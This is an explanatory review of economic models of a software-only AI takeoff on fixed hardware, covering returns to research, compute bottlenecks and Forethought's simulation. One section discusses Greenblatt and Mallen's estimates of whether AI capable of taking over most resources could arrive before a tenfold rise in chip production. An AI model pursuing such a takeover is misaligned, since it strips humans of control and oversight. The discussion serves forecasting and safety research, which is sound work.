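# Fixed Hardware and Growing Compute in Models of a Software-Driven AI Takeoff

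## How takeoff models turn research into AI progress

A software intelligence explosion is a period of accelerating AI progress in which AI systems improve AI software without needing additional chips. The idea goes back to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so each design could lead to a more capable successor. Sceptics have mostly replied that chips take years to design and manufacture, so a feedback loop that depends on new chips cannot run quickly. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) examined a feedback loop that needs no new chips because AI systems find better ways to use the hardware already installed.

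The models in this literature use equations to study two questions. The first is whether progress would speed up if AI systems did all the work of AI research using only the chips that existed at that point. The second is whether the answer changes when the models include the new chips that would probably keep arriving.

AI companies have not yet fully automated their research. According to figures from the developer Anthropic, cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI carried out 1% of the company's research and development on its own in March 2026 and 26% by August, with people overseeing it only in broad terms. A rough calibration in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the feedback is still too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it seems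 to be strengthening. Most of the models discussed here skip this transition and start at full automation, when AI can do every task of an AI researcher. Eth and Davidson call systems with this ability ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation").

### Two sources of progress and two inputs to research

Developers can make a better AI system by using more computing power ("compute") or by using it better. GPT-3, for example, was essentially a scaled-up GPT-2, and the added compute turned a model that produced mostly incoherent text into one that could hold a conversation and write working code. Developers get more compute by spending more on chips or by waiting for chip designers to improve them. Software, whose level is written S, covers everything else in this literature: algorithms, training data, fine-tuning, and the "scaffolding" of tools and prompts that surrounds a trained model. Effective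 compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it, so it can grow without new chips.

S is hard to quantify because some advances let AI systems do the same things with less compute, while others give them new abilities. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) counts software as having doubled when the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI system. It also counts a gain in ability as a doubling if it speeds up AI progress as much as twice the copies would have.

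Software research in turn has two inputs. Cognitive labour, written L, includes having ideas, designing tests, writing code and interpreting results. Experiment compute, written C, is the computing power researchers use to test those ideas. C is separate from the compute that runs AI researchers and from the compute that trains the final product. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments (training that did not feed directly into a public model) and 10% to final training runs.

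Today a company gets more research labour, L, by hiring. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) models L after full automation as the compute devoted to running AI researchers multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so better software directly increases L.

That staff could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per day, and that one researcher's daily work corresponds to about 500,000. That gives the equivalent of some 20 million researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as current ones, which may well be wrong at first.

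### A toy example with papers

A large workforce makes research fast, but whether research keeps accelerating is a separate question, which Eth and Davidson isolate with a toy example. In it, a fixed amount of hardware can at first run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so the same hardware can then run two AI researchers, then four, and so on. Throughout the example, the researchers' ability stays the same, and each one needs less compute to run as the software improves.

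Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly the number of papers needed for each doubling grows. Suppose it triples each time, from 2 to 6 to 18. Two researchers need three months for the 6 papers, and four researchers need four and a half months for the 18. Progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling, which is called a fizzle. If the number of papers grows only by half each time, from 2 to 3, the second doubling takes a month and a half and later ones take less. Ideas still get harder to find in this case, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty does.

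| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers | Papers triple | Papers double | Papers grow by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 4 papers, 2 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 8 papers, 2 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |

In the last column, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. These durations add up to a finite total, so the model predicts infinitely many doublings within eight months. No physical process can do this. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects it, and takes such a result as a sign that some factor outside the model must become dominant before then. The model can still describe much of the progress up to that point.

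The columns differ in the returns to software research, written r, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the toy example, cumulative effort is the running total of papers. When each doubling of software takes three times as many papers as the last, the running total also nearly triples with each doubling. Doubling the total therefore yields less than one doubling of software, and r is about 0.63. When each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, r is about 1.7. In the middle column, r is exactly 1 and progress continues at a constant exponential rate.

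A fizzle can still look fast to the people living through it. Eth and Davidson work through a case in which software doubles in the first month after full automation and r is 0.7. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before (41, 55, 74 and then 100 days), but software still improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year. If r were 3, the doublings after the first month would take 19, 12 and 7.6 days.

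Defining r this way assumes that each doubling of cumulative effort produces about the same number of software doublings, at least for a while. Eth and Davidson defend this assumption by arguing that researchers find the easy ideas first, while each idea improves software by a percentage rather than a fixed amount. They also cite solar panels and transistors, whose costs fell by a steady proportion with each doubling of cumulative production over several decades. They concede that most of this support is speculative or indirect, and that an error in the assumption could overturn their analysis. In addition, r cannot stay above 1 forever, because software on fixed hardware must eventually reach physical limits.

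### The law of motion

The toy example has only one input, labour. Forethought's model adds experiment compute, using an equation that economists took over from Charles Jones's 1995 theory of growth through research. Leaving out constants, it reads:

growth rate of S ∝ R^λ × S^(−β)

R = L^α × C^(1−α)

R is total research input, which combines thinking and experiments. The growth rate is a percentage rate, such as 10% a month, and "∝" means "is proportional to". Three exponents determine how the system behaves.

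λ (lambda) stands for researchers duplicating each other's work, which economists call the stepping-on-toes effect. If λ is 1, doubling research input at a given moment doubles the pace of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the input raises the pace by only about 41%, since some of the added researchers pursue the same ideas or wait for one another's results.

β (beta) stands for ideas getting harder to find. It is positive, so the same research input yields a lower growth rate when software is already good. With β at 1, each doubling of S halves the growth that a given amount of research can produce.

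α (alpha) is the weight of labour against experiment compute and lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1 experiments do not matter and thinking is everything. At α = 0.5 the two count equally: doubling the researchers while C stays put raises R by about 41%, and only doubling both inputs doubles it. This way of combining them assumes that labour can stand in for experiments to a moderate degree, a much-disputed assumption. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), find that the condition for an explosion becomes far stricter if the two are poorer substitutes.

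Now hold hardware fixed and automate research. C is a constant, and L is proportional to S, because software that is twice as good supplies twice the labour. Putting S in place of L turns the two equations into one:

growth rate of S ∝ S^(λα − β)

If λα is larger than β, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as software improves. If λα is smaller, growth slows. Dividing by β gives the condition in the form used from here on: with hardware fixed, progress accelerates only if

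r = λα/β > 1

Each doubling of software multiplies the time needed for the next one by 2^(β − λα). The toy example is the case where λ and α are both 1, and each doubling takes 2^β times as many papers as the last. If that number triples, β is about 1.58, and 1/β is the 0.63 found above.

This r is the same as the one defined by counting doublings. Suppose labour grows at a steady rate while C is constant. Cumulative labour then doubles whenever labour does, and software can keep growing steadily only if S^β grows in proportion to L^(λα). Each doubling of labour therefore goes with λα/β doublings of software. Because the two definitions agree, researchers can look for r in the record of human research, before AI has automated the field. After automation, each doubling of software also doubles labour, so software progress accelerates if that extra labour produces more than one further doubling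 of software.

Writers differ over what goes into r, and it is easy to compare two figures that measure different things. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses λ/β, without the α, and acknowledges that the simple model behind it leaves out the role of experiments. The omission can reverse the verdict. With made-up values of 0.6 for λ and 0.4 for β, λ/β is 1.5 and progress accelerates; with labour carrying half the weight, λα/β is 0.75 and progress fizzles. Chan and colleagues make a related point about data. Studies of other technologies often measure research input in dollars, which pay for equipment as well as people, whereas a model with a fixed stock of compute should count only the increase in labour and will arrive at a lower r. (Ord uses the letter r for something else again, the exponent 1 + λ − β, although his threshold for explosive growth also falls at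 1.)

Chan and colleagues convert the exponents into calendar time. They take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of central estimates from three subfields of AI research, and ignore any bottleneck from compute or data. Each doubling of software then takes about 76% as long as the last. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after roughly a year and a half. I would not rely heavily on these figures, because a λ above 1 means that researchers working in parallel help each other more than they get in each other's way, which the standard version of the model rules out.

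A different objection is that making labour proportional to software treats researchers as interchangeable, so that enough weak ones always equal a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that on this logic some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the cost of doing them, and an explosion requires both to improve fast enough. Ord also distinguishes efficiency from capability, but draws a milder conclusion. He argues that an equation about efficiency describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence, and may understate what is possible, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter.

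The last choice is whether to hold C and the chips that run the AI researchers constant. Eth and Davidson hold both constant but say hardware would probably not stay constant in reality, and Forethought calls its own assumption of no compute growth conservative. In the frozen-hardware scenario, compute stays at the level it had when AI research became fully automated, and any further progress has to come from software. In the growing-compute scenario, compute keeps rising after that point, either along a path the modeler sets or in response to investment and AI progress.

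## What "fixed hardware" holds constant and what it leaves free

A developer that buys no chips for a year can still double the compute it uses for experiments by serving fewer customers. Its total compute stays constant while its research compute grows, so "fixed hardware" is ambiguous unless a modeler specifies which quantity is fixed. There are at least five candidates: the world's stock of AI chips, one developer's total compute, the part of that compute used for experiments, the technology of the chips, and the size of the largest training run.

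### Which quantity each model freezes

Eth and Davidson define a software intelligence explosion as one that happens with "a constant amount of computer hardware". They rule out both extra spending on chips and better chip designs. They do not specify whose hardware is held constant, and their reasoning moves between the whole field and a single company. They compare the future AI workforce with the perhaps hundreds of thousands of people who do AI software research worldwide, but estimate its size from the compute needed to train one frontier system.

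Forethought's scenario is more specific: one developer uses ASARA internally, and "the compute used for AI R&D remains constant over time". This condition does not cover compute that serves customers. The only compute term in the equations is C, the compute for experiments, but the compute that runs the AI researchers must also be fixed, because the equations make labour proportional to software alone. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* also works at the company level, using data on the research compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

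Cunningham and colleagues start with a model that contains only training compute, which they hold fixed "for now". A richer version adds separate terms for experiment compute and for inference compute, which runs trained models. Their definition of a self-sustaining acceleration also rules out growth in human labour, so one that depended on hiring more people would not qualify. In a 2026 research note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of them list training compute, inference compute and experiments as separate possible bottlenecks, since a developer could run short of one while having plenty of another.

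Chip technology and the number of chips can also change separately. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes AI that improves software, AI that designs better chips, and AI and robots that build more chips. If chip technology stood still, a developer could still increase its compute by buying more chips of the same design. If designs improved but no new factories opened, compute would also grow. None of these authors holds only chip technology fixed. In the software explosion that Davidson and his co-authors describe, AI makes progress without better chips or more of them.

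Fixed hardware also caps the size of the largest training run, so researchers can't look for algorithms that only work at scales nobody has tried before. Eth and Davidson suspect that past researchers picked the easiest ideas at each new scale as hardware grew. Forethought treats this cap as a separate problem from the shortage of experiments and lowers its estimate of r once for each. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports evidence that the problem is serious. A University of Chicago team reviewed the literature, ran small-scale tests, and found that the largest past algorithmic advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

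A developer can still enlarge its biggest training run without new chips by giving the run a greater share of its existing chips or by running it longer. Fixed chips limit computation per day, not the total, so a six-month run uses twice as much compute as a three-month run on the same machines. Longer runs use up time, however, which is scarce if progress is accelerating.

Modelers must also choose when compute stops growing. They usually choose the point of full automation, but in a Forethought variant where AI speeds up research gradually, compute first doubles 12 times over five years (a factor of 4,096) and then stays fixed.

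### What can still change on the same chips

The number of AI researchers can grow as software improves, as in the toy example, but it can also jump at the start. Training a frontier system takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a developer that finishes training can use the same chips to run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the compute needed to train a frontier system could at the time run probably hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words per second, and that within a few years it would run many millions. The useful workforce might be much smaller at first. If an early system had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

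More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that a developer whose algorithms become twice as efficient can run twice as many experiments on AI systems of a given capability. If researchers could train a system like GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. The number of experiments can therefore grow while experiment compute stays constant, although the number of near-frontier experiments does not grow in this way.

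Training runs can become shorter even on fixed hardware. Eth and Davidson give the example of a 30-fold gain in training efficiency after a two-month run. The developer could use a factor of three to cut the next run to about 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable system. In another variant of Forethought's model, training time must halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles. Each halving uses up one doubling of software, so the pace typically doubles after six doublings of software instead of five. Forethought finds that this barely changes its overall results.

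Finally, a developer can move compute between running AI researchers, running experiments and serving customers. The law of motion from the previous section shows what this can achieve. Suppose a developer has an amount K of research compute and uses a share x of it to run AI researchers, leaving the rest for experiments. Total research input is then

R ∝ S^α × K × x^α × (1−x)^(1−α)

and R is largest when x equals α, the weight of labour. If labour and experiments count equally, the developer should split its compute in half. Moving from a split of 10% for researchers and 90% for experiments to an even one would raise R by two-thirds. With λ at 0.6, Forethought's central value, software progress would be about 36% faster.

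Moving compute from customers to research increases K instead. If a developer uses half its compute to serve customers and moves that half to research in the same proportions as before, R doubles and progress becomes about 52% faster.

Neither move affects the exponent λα − β, so reallocation gives a one-time increase in pace and cannot turn a fizzle into a lasting acceleration. A developer that kept shifting compute towards research could appear to accelerate for a while, until it had no more compute to shift. One that started with 20% of its compute in research could increase that amount only fivefold, a little over two doublings.

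Fixed-hardware models also leave out a cost of moving compute from customers to research. Customers bring in revenue, which a developer can normally spend on chips. If no one can add chips, one of the main reasons for serving customers disappears, so these models may make a complete switch to research look more attractive than it would be in practice.

### Three hard cases

Suppose the leading developer buys a rival's data centre. The buyer gains compute and the rival loses it, but the world has no more chips than before. Forethought's assumption fails for the buyer, because its research compute has grown, while an assumption that the world's stock of chips is fixed still holds. Anyone who watched only the buyer would see progress speed up and could mistake the effect of the purchase for the effect of better software.

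If the developer instead moves compute from customers to research, its total compute stays the same, but the compute in Forethought's equations rises. This violates the fixed-hardware assumption as Forethought words it, but not a broader assumption that the company's total compute is fixed.

Chips usually perform fewer useful operations per second than they could in principle, and faster low-level code can narrow the gap. A modeler who counts compute in chips would treat this as an improvement in software, while one who counts operations would treat it as growth in compute. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency by the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, and suggest training time as a simple way to measure it. The time needed to match GPT-2's performance in initial training fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Faster code shortens training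 time even if the number of operations stays the same, so it would count as algorithmic progress when measured by time but not when measured by operations. Forethought's definition, based on how many copies the same chips can run, also counts it as software. Either convention works if the modeler uses it consistently and does not count the gain twice.

| Quantity | Developer buys a rival's data centre | Developer moves compute from customers to research | Low-level code gets faster |
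|---|---|---|---|
| World's stock of chips | Same | Same | Same |
| Developer's total compute | Rises | Same | Same in chips, rises in operations |
| Developer's experiment compute | Rises if the new chips run experiments | Rises if experiments get a share | Same in chips, rises in operations |
| Chip technology | Same | Same | Same |
| Largest training run | Can rise | Can rise | Same in chips, can rise in operations |

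### Four uses of the assumption

A common reply to these models is that compute will keep growing. Whether this is an objection depends on why the modeler assumed fixed hardware.

Some authors make fixed hardware part of the definition of a software intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson require hardware to be constant, whereas Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks describes an acceleration "without needing more hardware". The second wording is weaker because it allows chips to keep arriving as long as the acceleration does not depend on them. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* likewise describes several years of progress compressed into one "just through software advances". Greenblatt and Mallen, two AI safety researchers, use the term "software-only singularity" for much the same thing, and accept that one could be feasible while a developer was also buying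 far more hardware. Under these weaker definitions, growing compute does not rule out a software intelligence explosion, though it would make one harder to identify while it was happening.

The definitions also differ in how much progress they require. In its note, Forethought requires a gain of five orders of magnitude in effective training compute in under a year. Greenblatt requires a gain of more than 500-fold above trend, or roughly five years of algorithmic progress. A moderately large explosion could meet one definition but not the other, whatever happened to hardware.

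Eth and Davidson also hold hardware constant to isolate a single feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues similarly hold outside inputs fixed and ask whether algorithmic efficiency grows faster as its level rises. The fact that compute will grow is not a good objection to this use either. A better objection is that nobody has observed the loop in isolation. The historical data on software progress come from years when compute was growing quickly, and Eth and Davidson acknowledge that much of the progress might disappear without that growth. The Chicago team's finding about large-scale validation supports this worry. This objection casts doubt on the models' estimates but does not affect the definition.

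The fixed-hardware assumption can also serve as a lower bound on speed. Growth in compute would then support the modeler's case, because it would bring additional progress. But the assumption is conservative only about compute. Forethought also assumes that nobody pauses to understand new developments, check safety or assess legal risk, and the main version of its model ignores the easy improvements that earlier AI systems would already have found. Both choices could make the simulated explosion too fast or too large. The bound would also fail if research compute shrank, for example because a developer gave more of it to customers. So although extra compute would add to the simulated progress, real progress could still be slower than the simulation.

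The objection applies most strongly when fixed hardware is used as a forecast, but Eth and Davidson do not use it that way. A weaker forecast, that compute may not change much before a software explosion is mostly over, is more plausible. Similarly, Davidson and colleagues think software could drive the vast majority of progress even if AI began to automate chip research at the same time, because software has the shortest delays.

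Their conclusions about political power depend on this forecast. They expect the owners of "(existing) AI chips and algorithms" to control a software explosion, most likely in the United States and possibly within one company. If progress also required better chips, firms in countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would share that control. Whether new chips arrive in time therefore matters a great deal, and a definition that excludes them cannot settle the question.

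### Takeover before a tenfold increase in chip production

Greenblatt and Mallen ask whether leading developers could build AI powerful enough to plausibly take over before they had to use AI to increase compute production more than tenfold. This question does not require compute to stay constant. By "takeover" they mean that the AI, perhaps with human partners, ends up controlling most resources. They call an AI "takeover-capable" if it would have more than a 25% chance of succeeding, assuming nobody else had access to powerful AI.

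The baseline for the tenfold increase is the existing trend, in which spending on chips and computation per dollar both rise each year. AI must also cause the increase, either by doing the work of expanding production or by earning enough money to pay for it. Converting factories from phone chips to AI chips does not count. A boom financed by investors impressed by AI counts only if AI's own labour and revenue would have been enough without them. The three hard cases above are easy to classify here, because none of them expands chip production.

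They prefer this question mainly for practical reasons. A developer that wanted to multiply chip production would have to work with much of the world economy, and outsiders would see fairly clearly that AI was transformative. Building factories would also slow the developer down and make it dependent on others. Greenblatt and Mallen imagine OpenAI selling AI labour to ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips. ASML and the Dutch government might then have a say in how AI developed, and might use it to push for more safety. They might never get that chance if AI became capable of takeover before chip production expanded.

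This question depends on more than whether software can accelerate on constant compute. Developers might reach takeover-capable AI without such an acceleration if ordinary progress were fast enough, if they could buy many more chips from existing production, or if someone found a large algorithmic advance. Automation might also give software a single boost big enough to reach that level before progress slowed. But a software-only acceleration might happen and still be too slow to produce takeover-capable AI, or to keep up with competitors who were expanding chip production.

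Greenblatt and Mallen estimate about a 75% chance that this path is feasible, if AI that dominates top human experts arrives before 2040, and about a 60% chance that it happens in practice. The estimates are close because Greenblatt and Mallen expect developers to avoid the slow work of expanding chip production if they can. They consider both estimates tentative, and are unsure whether a threefold increase would already have the political effects they associate with a tenfold one.

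It would be hard to tell how much of a chip boom came from AI revenue and how much from speculation, since investors often spend in anticipation of revenue. A commenter on the post also questioned the definition of "takeover-capable", arguing that existing AI might already meet it because a company or country with exclusive access to powerful AI would have an enormous advantage. Greenblatt agreed that the definition was problematic and suggested calling AI takeover-capable once plausible interventions on human institutions within a few months could no longer prevent a takeover.

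Another commenter doubted the probabilities, arguing that hardware, algorithms and spending have historically grown together, with hardware always the slowest to scale up, so it is unclear why algorithms should suddenly pull ahead. Greenblatt replied that he thought there was a roughly 50% chance that a software-only singularity was feasible. He estimated that algorithms had been improving three- to fourfold a year, while hardware grew about fourfold and the effective speed of research labour about 1.6-fold. The returns to adding AI researchers are high if labour produced most of that improvement, but if hardware did, they are low and a software-only acceleration is unlikely. Based on guesses and informal polling, he assumed that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly, which gives labour a weight of 0.6 and compute 0.4.

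## A model run with hardware frozen

As Greenblatt's guesses suggest, anyone who models a takeoff with fixed hardware faces the difficulty of deciding how much of past software progress researchers would have made if developers had not kept adding chips. Forethought had to choose a number for this share in the simulation it published in August 2025, which calculates how long each doubling of software takes after full automation.

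### What goes into the simulation

Full automation could replace each human researcher with one slightly better AI system or with a million of them, so Forethought has to specify the size of the new workforce. It assumes that each researcher is replaced by 30 AI systems of equal ability that think 30 times as fast. Research labour then rises 900-fold while experiment compute stays the same. Five AI researchers surveyed about this case expected overall progress to become 2 to 20 times faster, with an average of 5. If software accounts for half of progress, it would have to improve 10 times faster to produce that average. The law of motion gives about 15. With λ at 0.6 and α at 0.5, having 30 times as many researchers raises the pace only 2.8-fold, because many of them duplicate each other's work, and thinking 30 times as fast raises it another 5.5-fold. The simulation uses a range of 2 to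 32 with a median of 8. The median is lower than most of the estimates because weaker AI systems would probably have found many of the easy improvements before full automation.

The returns to software research, r, range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. A related input, p, is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of parallel researchers doubles. It equals λα in the law of motion and has a median of 0.3.

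The last input is how far software can improve on fixed chips. Forethought supposes that a developer trains ASARA with 10^28 arithmetic operations. A rough estimate for a human brain over a lifetime of learning is 10^24, about four orders of magnitude less. Forethought widens this gap to a range of two to six orders of magnitude, then adds four to ten more for ways software could surpass the brain, such as better-chosen training data or AI systems that share their internal states directly instead of putting them into words. The total is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

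This is the least certain of the inputs. Forethought calls the estimate guesswork and singles it out as a massive uncertainty. GPT-2's training time fell 700-fold, which is less than three orders of magnitude, and even the low end of the estimated range is about twice that on a logarithmic scale.

### From one doubling to the next

Software had recently been doubling about every 3 months, by Forethought's estimate. The efficiency of training doubled only about every 6 months, but a developer can use more efficient training to build a more capable system, and Forethought counts that as worth about two doublings of the number of copies. An eightfold speed-up shortens the 3 months to 11.4 days. From there the simulation applies one rule:

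next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

This is the factor 2^(β − λα) from the law of motion, rewritten so that r appears directly. At the medians, the exponent is 0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1) = −0.05, so the second doubling takes 96.6% as long as the first.

Because r cannot stay above 1 forever, the simulation lowers it by a fixed amount after each doubling, so that it reaches zero at the limit of software. The median limit is 11 years of AI progress away. Forethought assumes that software supplied half of past progress, so reaching the limit with software alone takes 22 years' worth of software progress, or 88 doublings. The table applies this rule to three starting values of r, with the other inputs at their medians.

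| r at the start | First five doublings, in days | Doublings in the first year | Equivalent years of past AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 11.4, 13.1, 15.1, 17.5, 20.4 | about 12 | 1.5 |
| 1.2 | 11.4, 11.0, 10.7, 10.3, 10.1 | about 35 | 4.4 |
| 2.4 | 11.4, 10.1, 9.0, 8.0, 7.1 | about 82 | 10 |

In the median run, the doubling time falls to 8.6 days after about five months. By then r has fallen to 1, and each subsequent doubling takes longer than the one before. Software doubles 35 times in the year, compared with 32 if it had kept its initial doubling time of 11.4 days. So nearly all the speed comes from the jump at the start, and the feedback loop mainly keeps progress from slowing down. With r at 0.6, the loop is too weak to do that, and software doubles only 12 times in the year.

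With r at 2.4, software doubles about every five hours at its fastest, which is hard to believe if anyone has to train or test anything between doublings. Forethought's version with progressively shorter training runs partly addresses this, but the basic rule sets no minimum time for an experiment.

The model also assumes, for convenience, that r falls in a straight line. Forethought says r might instead stay high until software is close to its limit, or drop early because many of the remaining improvements need huge experiments that a developer with frozen hardware cannot run.

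Treating software as one quantity leaves out another way progress can stall. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system whose overall cost is the sum of the costs of two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If the two cost the same at first, reducing the cost of the improvable one to nearly zero can at most double overall efficiency. They expect such "growth spurts" because AI will probably be better at improving some parts of model training than others.

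### Why software has to run twice as fast to keep up

In these results, a year of progress means a year of overall AI progress at roughly the 2020–2024 pace, when developers were both adding compute and improving software. The simulated progress comes from software alone, so fitting three years of progress into one requires six years' worth of software improvement, which is 24 doublings, or one every 15 days on average.

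If software supplied half of past progress, as assumed here, freezing compute halves the overall pace. Software would then have to improve twice as fast as before just to restore the old pace, and a twofold speed-up is the low end of Forethought's range. If software supplied only a third of past progress, the median run would produce about three years of progress in its first year instead of 4.4.

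Forethought ran the simulation many times, drawing each input at random from its range. At least three years of progress fitted into one year in 57% of runs, and at least ten years did in 18%. The same amounts of progress fitted into four months in 41% and 12% of runs. Forethought rounds the one-year results to 60% and 20% and says readers should take at most one significant figure seriously. Fitting thirty years of progress into one year would require either about 30 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains or a major new paradigm.

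All of these percentages assume full automation and depend heavily on where the range for r is centred. The draws give equal weight to equal ratios, so a range from 0.4 to 3.6 has a median of 1.2 and puts r above 1 in 58% of runs. An equally wide range with a median of 0.8 would put r above 1 in only 40%.

### Correcting r for frozen hardware

Nobody has measured r with compute held fixed, so Forethought starts from a computer vision study by the research group Epoch, which found that training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times whenever the number of researchers doubled. Forethought then adjusts this figure five times.

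| Reason for the step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Starting point: computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also yields more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting bring further gains | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| No new scales of hardware open up | 1.7 |
| Software is closer to its limits by 2030 | 1.2 |

Forethought's cut in r from 4 to 3 is a judgement. The starting estimate credits all progress to researchers, but if experiment compute was also growing, some of that progress came from compute. Under the law of motion, r must then be multiplied by labour's share of the growth in research input. With labour and compute weighted equally, as in Forethought's median case, that share is three quarters only if useful experiment compute grew a third as fast as research labour.

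Raw compute grew much faster than that. In its defence, Forethought argues that the most important experiments are near-frontier ones, and that developers could not run more of these as their hardware grew because the largest training runs grew as well. It concludes that compute growth helped past researchers less than the raw figures suggest. This argument fails to the extent that researchers also learned from the growing number of small and medium-sized experiments.

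Forethought cuts r from 3 to 1.7 by comparing two estimates of progress in image recognition. OpenAI measured the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months. Epoch, which did not fix the performance level, estimated a doubling time of 9 months. Forethought attributes the difference to new hardware scales and multiplies r by 9/16. But OpenAI's figure covers 2012 to 2019, Epoch's runs to 2022, and the two teams used different methods, so some of the gap may not come from scale.

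The cut could be larger, based on a separate estimate. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the efficiency of initial training improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. In log terms, the small-scale rate is 44% of the frontier rate, which is lower than 9/16 (56%). Using 44% would lower r from 3 to 1.3, and the final adjustment would then take it to about 0.9, so a modest change in one correction is enough to move the central estimate across the threshold. The comparison isn't exact, because a developer with frozen hardware would be stuck at today's frontier scale, not at a small scale where researchers have had years to find the easy improvements.

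The last step lowers r from 1.7 to 1.2, for reasons that have little to do with hardware. Forethought assumes that software improves by about three orders of magnitude before full automation and that each order of magnitude lowers r by a tenth of its starting value. Without the two hardware corrections, the same step would lower r from 4 to 2.8. With an equally wide range around that median, r would start above 1 in about 97% of runs instead of 58%. Most of the doubt about acceleration in this simulation therefore comes from the assumption that hardware stops growing.

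Eth and Davidson similarly lower their range, in one step, from about 1 to 4 to about 0.5 to 2. They expect that running fewer and smaller experiments would slow progress but not stop it. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, so AI researchers might also learn about large systems from small ones. The researchers could also find bugs before running an experiment, stop it once the result was clear, and shift their effort to prompting and scaffolding, which need little compute.

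Eth and Davidson's starting range already includes generous upward adjustments. The central estimates for particular fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve satisfiability problems, a type of logic puzzle. Halving these figures leaves only the satisfiability estimate above 1. Eth and Davidson reach a higher range by allowing up to a doubling for techniques applied after initial training, and plausibly another doubling for new abilities that efficiency measures miss.

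In an appendix to its study, Forethought estimates r from improvements in how efficiently AI systems run, and gets a value between 1 and 2. It takes this to mean there is a fairly good chance of acceleration even without gains in ability. However, the estimate omits Forethought's own corrections for frozen experiment compute and frozen scale, which together would lower the range to about 0.4 to 0.8. With those corrections, acceleration on frozen hardware probably requires AI systems to become smarter as well as more numerous.

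### How much credit to give compute

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* replaces the judgement about experiment compute with a calculation. If software has been growing at a steady rate, the law of motion implies

r = α × g_S / (α × g_L + (1 − α) × g_C)

where g_S, g_L and g_C are the growth rates of software, research labour and experiment compute. The denominator is the growth of total research input, and the α on top is the price of freezing compute, since only labour can grow after that.

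The article uses figures for language models and for OpenAI from about the end of 2022. Software grew at a continuous rate of 1.1 a year (roughly tripling), labour at 0.85 (a little more than doubling) and compute at 1.3 (growing more than three and a half times). The article sets the weight of compute using a standard result in economics, that a company spending its money well gives each input a share of the budget equal to its weight in production. OpenAI's 2024 budget contained about $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, a compute share of 59%. That share rises to about 75% if the calculation counts only research staff, includes their equity and uses a wider measure of research spending. The article settles on two thirds, which leaves a third for labour.

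Total research input then grew at a rate of 1.15 a year, slightly faster than software, and labour supplied only a quarter of that growth. The ratio of software growth to growth in research input is 0.96. Multiplying by labour's weight of one third gives an r of about 0.32, so software progress on frozen hardware would slow down. The article also divides higher estimates, based on counts of published papers, by three, and they too fall below 1.

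Forethought attributes three quarters of past growth in research input to labour, compared with one quarter in this calculation. The table shows how r changes with the weight of labour when the growth rates stay the same. In the last column, each doubling of training efficiency counts as two doublings of software, as in Forethought's simulation.

| Weight of labour, α | r, counting training efficiency | r, counting gains in ability as well |
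|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 1/2 | 0.51 | 1.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 0.84 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.29 | 2.59 |

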